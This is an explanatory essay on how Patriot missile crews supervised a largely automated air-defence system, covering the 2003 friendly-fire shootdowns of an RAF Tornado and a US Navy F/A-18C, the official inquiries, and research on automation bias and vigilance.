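# Why people who supervise automated weapons miss the machine's errors

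## What does it mean to supervise an automated weapon?

In an automated weapon, a computer does some or all of the work of finding a target, judging what it is and firing at it. An operator usually stays at the controls, but watches the machine do the aiming and firing that a gunner once did. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, in which the machine runs the task while a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed. The concept goes back to the 1960s, but Drzymala, Graves and colleagues point out that researchers have largely neglected it in air and missile defence.

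That neglect is odd, because air defence was automated early. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, was among the first American battlefield weapons able to fire with little direct human oversight. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and the Army asked its own research laboratory why. John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who investigated, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He has since published two accounts of how the crew's job changed.

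### The battery and its crew

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which takes about 90 soldiers to operate, according to *Patriot*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS. A battery has one radar, up to eight launchers, a generator truck, a set of antenna masts and a control station. The radar steers its beam electronically across one sector of the sky without turning. It searches, tracks, sends identification queries and guides the missiles, work that other systems of its day spread over nine radars. The early system's launchers stood within a kilometre of the radar. CSIS reports that an upgrade in 1993 let the Army place them up to ten kilometres away. The control station is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for the early system.

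The station is a shelter on the back of a truck, with two consoles and a radio position. A tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the orders on when a unit may fire. A tactical control assistant carries out the launch commands, and a third soldier runs the communications. Under the 1987 manual, one console operator started and monitored engagements, while the other was responsible for preventing friendly fire, meaning attacks on aircraft from one's own side or an ally.

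Up to six batteries answer to a battalion command post, where a tactical director and an assistant sit at similar consoles. The post has no radar. It combines the batteries' tracks into one picture, resolves conflicting identifications, and can order a battery to engage or hold fire. The battalion answers to an Army brigade but usually gets permission to shoot from the Air Force. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) warned commanders that the organization controlling a unit's fire was sometimes not the one commanding the unit, as in Europe, where the Air Force controlled the long-range batteries. The people who decide when a crew may fire can therefore belong to a different service from the one that trained it.

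### From detection to launch

The U.S. Army's 1987 manual divided a Patriot firing into nine steps, from searching for targets to checking whether the target was destroyed. Some of the detail is dated, because Patriot was used only against aircraft then and its software has changed many times since. But the choice between two firing modes near the end of the sequence still existed in 2003.

The sequence starts when the radar detects an object and begins to follow it. The object is now a "track", the term for anything the radar system is following, real or false. The battery reports the track to the battalion, whose computer checks whether another unit is already following the same object.

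The next step is to classify and identify the track. Classification is the system's judgement of what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a missile, and identification is the judgement of whose it is. The best evidence for identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A valid answer in the military code Mode 4 makes the track a "true friend" at once. Silence doesn't show whose the track is, because it could come from an enemy, an airliner or a friend with broken equipment.

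The computer scores every other track. A track gains points for behaviour expected of a friend, such as flying along an agreed safe corridor, and loses points for behaviour the unit has listed as hostile, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer adds up the points and labels the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. It uses different point values for peacetime, rising tension and war. An operator can overrule a label, or switch off the scoring and label every track by hand. The Army advised against labelling by hand because it considered automatic labels faster and more consistent, and because they left operators free for unusual cases.

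A standing order then determines which labels the system may fire on automatically, and the order can differ from one block of airspace to another. Under "weapons free", the system may fire automatically on tracks labeled unknown or hostile. Under "weapons tight", it may fire automatically only on hostile tracks. Under "weapons hold", it may not fire automatically at all, though an operator can still engage a hostile track manually. To fire on a track labeled friendly, the operator must first change the label.

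For each track that remains eligible, the computer calculates how long the target will take to reach whatever the battery is defending and subtracts the time a Patriot missile needs to reach the target. If an aircraft is 50 seconds from an airfield and the missile would take 35, the battery has 15 seconds left to launch. The computer ranks the threats in a queue by time and by the importance of what they threaten, and recalculates the queue every second.

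Up to this point, the crew does the same work in both firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator sees the ranked queue and a countdown to when a shot has a good chance of hitting, and the system does not fire until he presses the engage button. In automatic mode, the same display counts down to when the system will fire by itself. To stop it, someone must order a hold or a cease-fire, or relabel the track as friendly, before the countdown ends. The software keeps each target on the queue for a minimum "operator override time" so that someone can look at it before the system fires. The unit set this time, anywhere from zero to 30 seconds.

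Just before launch, the system sends one more IFF query, and a valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot. If the IFF equipment is out of action, the system skips this check and continues with the launch. An operator can still abort the missile in flight if he realises in time that he should.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation use some terms loosely, and Patriot's two modes help to define them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) places control on a scale. At one end is manual control, in which people perform most or all of the task, as a Patriot crew would if it had to find, identify and rank every target unaided. Under in-the-loop control, the machine does much of that work, but a person keeps the key decisions and nothing happens until that person acts. Patriot works this way in semi-automatic mode. Under on-the-loop control, which Hawley also calls supervisory control, the machine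 acts unless a person stops it, as Patriot does in automatic mode. At the other end is full autonomy, where nobody can intervene. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, used the older terms "management by consent" for in-the-loop control and "management by exception" for on-the-loop control.

The modes differ in only one step out of nine, which is less than their names suggest. A crew in semi-automatic mode with automatic identification switched on, as the Army recommended, decides whether to fire, but it relies on a label the computer assigned and a queue the computer ranked. If the label is wrong, the crew has to find that out from another source. Semi-automatic mode does change what happens when a distracted, confused or slow crew does nothing. The target gets through, whereas in automatic mode the system shoots it down.

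Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it was close to all-or-nothing, and operators had few chances to influence the engagement logic as it ran. The 1987 manual describes plenty of controls, but most are settings that a unit enters before the battle (corridors, zones, priorities) or switches that affect a whole area at once. Only a few controls stop a shot at one particular track, and the operator has to use them during the countdown, so Hawley's description seems fair. Whether this authority amounts to human control in a legal sense is a separate question.

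### Logic from another war

Patriot began in 1961 as an Army plan to replace two older anti-aircraft missiles, Hawk and Nike Hercules. Hawley describes its semi-automatic mode as slightly more automated than Hawk. But an engineer at the prime contractor told him that the company had adapted the logic for the automatic mode from Safeguard.

Safeguard was the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept Soviet nuclear warheads. Once its operators had permission to start, the computer ran the battle more or less alone. This design suited the job because no friendly aircraft fly at the edge of space, and an object arriving there during a nuclear attack, when in Hawley's phrase "all bets are off", needs little interpretation. A wasted interceptor is also trivial compared with a warhead that gets through.

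Patriot works much lower down, in air that it shares with friendly fighters, helicopters, drones and airliners as well as with the enemy. Many tracks there are ambiguous, and a wrong guess can kill an allied crew. Hawley concluded in his early studies for the Army that the automatic logic was too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft. A brittle machine tends to fail in unusual or ambiguous cases that its rules do not fit. Imagine a friendly pilot whose IFF set has failed and who leaves the safe corridor to get around a storm. He earns no points for IFF or for staying in the corridor, and the scoring rules don't account for the weather. A controller who heard his radio call would know at once who he was, but the system would follow its rules correctly and still not label him a "friend".

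The hard cases therefore fall to the operator, if, as Hawley adds, the operator has the time and expertise to handle them. The machine handles the routine tracks, on which a person would rarely go wrong either. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) found that Patriot's developers had paid little explicit attention to what the operator's remaining tasks were or whether people could reasonably perform them. The developers had assumed that operators would make up for the system's known weaknesses in classifying tracks, but no one had tested this assumption.

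### How automatic became normal

The sources disagree on what the Army first told its crews to do with the automatic mode. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service, which he dates to January 1984, the guidance was not to use it. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard had made it available and because some Cold War emergency might call for it. Yet the U.S. Army's manual of February 1987 calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode", on the ground that future conflicts would be intense. The two accounts may both be right, because Hawley also remembers a school of thought in the Army that favoured automatic operation from the start, and its view could have prevailed between 1984 and 1987. The manual also left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, so units may not have followed its preference in the field. Still, official doctrine already favoured the automatic mode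 four years before the Gulf War, and for use against aircraft, for which Hawley thought it unsuitable, so it probably did not take a war to make the Army accept the mode.

In July 1988 the Army deployed PAC-1, a software upgrade that let Patriot engage a new kind of target, tactical (short-range) ballistic missiles. A second upgrade, PAC-2, improved the warhead and fuse. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage them.

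The reason was time. Bertuccelli put the flight of an Iraqi Al Hussein, a type of Scud, at six to seven minutes and that of the smaller Al Samoud at three to four. He estimated that the defenders needed roughly 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 more to load data into the interceptor. But the crew has less than the full flight time to decide, because the battery must first pick the missile up and the interceptor needs time to reach it. Hawley reports that in one of the 2003 shootdowns, the time left for a person to decide was under ten seconds.

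How many Scuds Patriot stopped in 1991 is still disputed, and CSIS calls the later studies inconclusive, but the effect on doctrine is clearer. By 1997 the U.S. Army was instructing units to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode, explaining that the system was designed to work that way and that operators had very little time to decide. The argument is strong for that one kind of target, and Hawley accepts it because he thinks the engagement is too complex and too fast for a person in the loop. But the argument depends on how the track is classified. The operator has only seconds to decide because the system has classified the track as a ballistic missile.

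There were warnings. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, which he attributes to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. Army operational tests after the war also produced misclassified tracks.

Patriot's operators became supervisors "by degrees", according to Hawley, as each upgrade added automation to meet a faster or more complicated threat. Their consoles and job titles stayed much the same, but their work shifted from controlling engagements to watching them. The last upgrade before the Iraq war was the largest. It introduced the PAC-3 missile, which destroys its target by flying straight into it and has its own radar seeker for the final approach. A launcher could carry sixteen of them in place of four older missiles, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army handbook. The Army declared the missile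 ready for combat in August 2002, seven months before the invasion.

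## What happened in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003?

The United States had up to 40 Patriot batteries in the region during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and four allies had another 22. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that these batteries were assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft. In both shootdowns the display showed a missile, so the crews did not know they were firing at aircraft.

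US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war, by Hawley's count. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The other two targets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, so 18% of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. That percentage excludes the many false alarms on which crews held their fire. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery.

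### False missiles in Kuwait

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes false missile tracks that Patriot crews saw before the invasion. Riggs, a television reporter from Dallas, spent several weeks with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared on the battalion's displays as ballistic missiles. More often, a missile track appeared where nothing was flying. Soldiers in the operations centre were once watching an incoming missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

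Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks before coming to Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports on them for higher command. Raytheon's trainer tried to make the system reproduce them so that crews could practise, but failed. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report made public by mistake, nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. Riggs estimated that there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war.

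Patriot had also targeted friendly forces in earlier exercises. According to a military spokesperson cited in the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, it targeted friendly aircraft twice during an evaluation in March 2000, and simulated engagements of friendly forces happened again in April 2002.

The crews in Riggs's battalion had learned before the war that some of the missiles on their screens were false, but nobody had given them a reliable way to tell which.

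### The Tornado, 22 March

Most of the public facts about the first shootdown come from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry. Tornado ZG710 was the rear aircraft of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. The pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

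The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer had classified the track by its flight profile and its lack of an IFF response. The Army had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that a jet descending towards the air base fitted them. According to McCarthy (2013), *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives.

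The battery queried the track by IFF and got no reply. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, as well as the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the crew had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The RAF Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF set had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. McCarthy treats the missing Mode 1 codes as a lost double-check, but Mode 1 might not have helped, since a power failure could have silenced both modes.

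The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. Without a data link, they saw only what their own radar detected. McCarthy judged the relay too slow to settle whether an incoming missile was real. The RAF Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion's network, not that the computer was firing on its own.

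The evidence suggests that a person launched the missile. The Board had witness statements from American as well as British personnel, and the Ministry of Defence wrote that "the Patriot crew launched the missile". US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, also found that the crew had fired. In the most explicit account, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) writes that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and that the operator accepted the system's wrong identification.

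Two remarks suggest that the battery that shot down the Tornado may have been firing automatically. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley describes a precaution after the Tornado's loss that let batteries "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests they were already in it. But Hawley also specifies that the batteries in the later shootdown were in automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles, and the system had misidentified the Tornado as a different kind of target. Perhaps crews could let the computer fire at ballistic missiles but decide for themselves whether to fire at other targets. That would reconcile the accounts, though none of these authors says so. If so, the crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot, and the aircraft would probably have landed if they had done nothing.

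How long they had is less certain. The RAF Board put it at about one minute, but Hawley wrote in 2007 that it was less than ten seconds. One may have counted from when the symbol appeared and the other from when the system was ready to fire, but this is a guess. Hawley may also have been writing loosely, since he gives his figure as an example of how short decisions are against ballistic missiles, and the display did not show a ballistic missile that night. The Board's figure seems safer because it comes from an inquiry into this one event.

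The Board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. With a minute to decide, the crew could have used some of it to watch the track, but with under ten seconds and what looked like a missile aimed at its own position, it could hardly have risked waiting.

### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later an American F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it, according to the Los Angeles Times. The pilot fired a missile that homes on radar emissions and knocked out the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. The accounts match on these points, though Bertuccelli dates the incident to 25 March.

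According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. Coyle thought the pilot had probably detected a missile radar pointing at him but couldn't tell whose it was. The newspaper wrote that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. That may be true, but Patriot's radar routinely tracks friendly aircraft, so the lock doesn't show that anyone meant to shoot. There is no public information on what the battery's display showed, what its crew believed or how long either side had to decide.

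The incident is weak evidence about people who supervise machines, because the known mistake was that of a pilot flying an aircraft. It does show that friendly aircraft and Patriot batteries were both being mistaken for the enemy, and that pilots had come to fear Patriot. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, quotes an F-16 pilot as saying that the Patriots "scared the hell out of us", and an airman who remarked that the damaged battery was one radar fewer to target them. The F-16 had hit the battery with an anti-radiation missile, which is what another Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for.

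### The F/A-18C, 2 April

Hawley reports that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby as a safeguard. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so their computers kept detecting and classifying ballistic missiles, but the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at a target before a battery fired.

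Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk in one of two F/A-18s flying near Karbala. Below them the Army's 3rd Infantry Division, protected by Patriot batteries, was advancing on Baghdad, about 50 miles away. Riggs had heard intelligence officers predict heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area, and he reports that the Patriot crews were on high alert. He had left the battalion by then, so this part of his account depends on unnamed sources.

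The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported on a summary of Central Command's account, which became public that December. In that account, a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion command post, where the staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front detected the aircraft and made the same mistake. Its operators concluded that the missile was aimed at them and the troops they were defending. With each report, everyone involved became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

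That confidence was poorly founded, because the two batteries used the same kind of radar and the command post built its picture from their data. A flaw that caused an error in one part of this network could easily cause the same error in the rest, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Riggs describes the display at the forward battery, which he names as Echo, in more detail. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. The computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. To the crew, the track looked unlike any false one they had seen. The command post's display also showed another object, which the system had labelled unknown.

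The tactical director at the command post then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer needed only a track that it had classified as a threat, a workable shot and a launcher able to fire. It already had the track, and only the standby setting was preventing it from firing. The order took the launchers off standby, and the first available one fired.

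In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, as the director intended, but they would not have fired until an operator pressed the engage button. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The new safeguard had made this mistake easier, because an order that still sounded like routine preparation had become the last human decision before a launch.

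NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors then launched, and that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The Post paraphrased the order, reporting that the command post "ordered that two missiles be launched", which would make the launch deliberate. Central Command's wording fits Hawley's explanation better than the Post's paraphrase does. So does the account Riggs had published ten months earlier, in which the order started an automated launch of two missiles.

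Central Command's published findings do not give the crew's decision time, and Riggs writes only that seconds remained before the predicted impact. The operators' one quick check was a console tab that displays a track's flight data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could read it. White saw two flashes and tried to evade, but the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. The crew saw the target disappear from the screen and celebrated.

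According to Riggs, the other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. About 100 miles to the south, soldiers in a battery called Alpha saw the jet's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. They had time to do so because they were further from the front. If the account is accurate, Alpha's soldiers caught the error while operating the same system on the same night, and the clearest difference between them and the battery that fired is that they had more time.

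The next day Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but held fire because it did not trust the system. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again in that war.

### A misread aircraft or a false track?

The sources disagree about what the system had detected on 2 April. Central Command concluded that operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and so did Hawley in 2007. By 2017 Hawley was saying instead that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, and that the battery had fired a PAC-3 interceptor at a missile that did not exist. In this account, the interceptor switched on its own radar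 seeker as it neared the predicted position, and the seeker found White's F/A-18. Hawley does not say why he changed his account.

These versions may be closer than they seem. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, though he presented it only as a guess. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. When two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, one of them can generate a ghost target at a false position. This false track would exist only because a real aircraft was nearby, and an interceptor sent after it might well find that aircraft.

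One detail from Riggs favours the older version. Two F/A-18s were flying together, and the command post saw two objects, one labelled a missile and the other unknown. The unknown was probably White's companion, since its symbol later changed to a missile as well, which suggests that the first missile track was White's own jet. But the radars were also showing other friendly aircraft in the region, so the match between two objects and two jets doesn't settle the question.

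The cause of the error affects whether an operator could have caught it. If the system misread a real aircraft, the flight data would have shown an aircraft's speed, and a glance could have exposed the error. If the track was an artefact, its speed might have looked right for a missile, and a careful operator could have checked it and still been wrong.

### What the inquiries concluded

A week after White's death, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate hearing that human and mechanical error "may be both" to blame. Investigators then spent more than a year on the incidents, and much of what they wrote is secret. The Defense Science Board published a short summary and kept its full report classified. The Army board of inquiry's reports were also classified when Hawley quoted from them in 2007. Central Command released summaries of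 its findings, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary of the RAF Board's. According to the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, White's father put a copy of the accident report on a website.

Even investigators with full access lacked some data. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in White's case were working, and the Defense Science Board conceded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

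The RAF Board dealt only with the Tornado. It named eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

| Factor | What the RAF Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat. |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft. |
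| Firing doctrine and training | The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on how to spot false alarms. |
| Battery working alone | The crew lacked the wider air picture that would have made them more likely to recognise a friend. |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. |
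| Routing and airspace control | The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were. |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading. |

Five of the eight concern Patriot and the way the Army used it. Some of these could have been fixed easily. McCarthy points out that battalion staff could have read out narrower classification criteria over the radio relay for the crew to enter by hand.

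*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command instead blamed a failure in the aircraft's IFF, which led the Patriot system to misidentify it. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The RAF Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes. IFF failures are also foreseeable, so blaming one leaves open why the system would mistake a returning aircraft for a missile when it sends no IFF reply.

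In its summary of the F/A-18C shootdown, Central Command described how the batteries and the command post had reinforced one another's mistake, and it recorded the breach of launch procedures. The Post noted that the summary did not explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft for a faster missile. A spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, but according to Hawley, the Army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch.

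The Army board was harsher about the institution. In the passages Hawley quotes, it criticised "rote drills" in training, called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and blamed a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

The Defense Science Board reviewed all three incidents together and identified three shortfalls. One was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Another was too little situational awareness (knowing what is around you, what it means and what it is likely to do next). Patriot batteries, Navy ships and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and software to pool their data and agree on what each track was, so a battery could be "very much alone". Military planners tended to assume that this sharing was already happening.

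The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy and the displays and software built around it. The Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

With so few missiles among so many flights, a large share of even a very good classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose that a system correctly recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would report about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones, so about half the missile symbols an operator saw would be friendly aircraft. The two actual shootdowns amounted to roughly one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up almost a fifth of the engagements.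 The Board similarly reasoned that some 60 batteries watching all those aircraft created millions of possible sightings, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success", since no missile that threatened a defended area caused damage or death. The same trust in the system may have served the crews well against real missiles. But the Board criticised the Army for preparing them for a different kind of war, and recommended giving operators more control over what the system did.

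### The Army laboratory's causal model

These inquiries explain the accidents mainly through conditions in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, wanted to know how such accidents had become almost inevitable. He asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Through the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and work. That October, they presented Vane with a chain of causes.

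The chain starts with "undisciplined automation", an idea Hawley took from earlier research. Designers automate a task, and users adopt the result, without properly considering how this affects the people involved. Operators are left with the tasks the machine cannot do, and Patriot's developers had neglected those tasks, including how to train people for them.

The Army's failure to act on the system's weaknesses and its faith in technology made this worse. The developers never fully corrected the misclassification seen in operational tests, and training courses and operating procedures did not cover it. The Army's own board criticised its faith in technology, which Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had strengthened. Units developed a culture of reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question", and users continued to believe that it would not confuse aircraft with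 missiles.

Drill-based training and the posting of inexperienced soldiers to key positions then left crews poorly equipped to question what they saw. The result was automation bias, in which people give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies. Hawley expected this bias to appear as poor monitoring and a readiness to do whatever the machine recommended. On this view, the operators in 2003 did what the Army had trained them to do, and most of the causes lay in decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, also places causes well before the battle. It traces the Patriot shootdowns to the point at which the Army set its software requirements, and to weak ties between the developers and the soldiers who would use the system.

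In 1992, eleven years before the incidents, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the war, a senior technical specialist on the investigating team read it and told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". This counts in favour of Hawley's model, since most accident explanations are devised only afterwards. But it also means that he came to the investigation with a view already formed, and the model was never meant to test that view. Vane had not asked for another dissection of the incidents, so the team explained broadly how they became likely and did not trace what each operator did.

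This explanation fits the Tornado case well. The RAF Board independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, and that a crew willing to wait would probably have seen the track reclassified. The F/A-18C case is a weaker fit. By 2 April commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer wanted the system to fire unchecked, and the soldiers in White's case had been dealing with false missiles for weeks. They did believe the missile they saw that night was real, but the launch followed from a misunderstanding about which mode the batteries were in, and a thoroughly sceptical director could have made the same mistake.

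## Why do people who watch a machine stop noticing its errors?

Major General Vane's email to the Army Research Laboratory about long boredom and one minute of panic began, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" When he met the laboratory's team, according to Hawley, he complained more broadly of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation".

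Psychologists treat these as different problems. A person's attention can fade during a watch, which is the vigilance decrement. A person can also check a machine less often than its reliability warrants, which is complacency, or look at the display and still not understand the situation, which is a loss of situational awareness. (Accepting a machine's wrong advice is a related problem with its own experiments.)

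The Patriot computer did the detecting. The crews saw the missile symbols on their screens and reacted quickly, but they failed to notice that the symbols were wrong. In most laboratory studies of watching, people look for a signal such as a flash or a hidden object, so applying the results to Patriot means treating the machine's error as the signal.

### Attention over a long watch

Research on vigilance began with British airborne radar observers, who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines in the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from a National Academies study of tank crews, reports that the observers missed more and more echoes as a patrol went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

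Mackworth published his "clock test" in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. In sessions of up to two hours, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, performance dropped after the first half hour and stayed low, but a 30-minute break restored it completely. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Mackworth told a further group to expect more skips whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone", but this made no difference. So the telephone message may have worked more because it interrupted the task than because of its content.

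The drop was fairly small. The National Academies put it at about 10% in the first half hour, with a slower decline after that. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and concluded that the loss of attention is essentially complete after about 35 minutes and is "small in amount". If that holds for air defence, an operator six hours into a shift is not much worse at spotting things than one who has been on for 40 minutes. The operator may be slower, though. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, they took longer and longer to notice changes. A delay of a few seconds matters little on most watches, but it matters a great deal when the operator has only a minute to decide.

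Researchers still disagree about what declines. A person may miss more signals because he has become worse at telling them from background, or because he now wants more evidence before he reports one. Signal detection theory distinguishes these explanations by measuring sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of non-signals he wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer reports 84% of signals and 16% of non-signals. His d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If he then demands one standard deviation more evidence, he reports 50% of signals and about 2% of non-signals, so his d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2. He now misses half the signals, even though he can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

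*The vigilance decrement* (2025) reviews 75 years of this research and describes how opinion has shifted. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s mostly found that observers became stricter as time passed. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell too, with a mean effect size of 0.73, which psychologists would call moderate to large. The review gives two reasons for caution. Observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to estimate. Also, observers who spend part of the watch daydreaming or looking away will report fewer signals and fewer false alarms, and their results are hard to distinguish from those of observers who have become both stricter and less sensitive.

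Grier (2003) describes watching as hard and stressful work, whereas Vane's word "boredom" suggests an idle mind. People on a long watch report fatigue, restlessness and headaches, which fits the idea that sustained effort drains their ability to pay attention. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that people cannot sustain perfect attention.

### Errors that almost never come

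A signal's rarity seems to matter more than the length of the watch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

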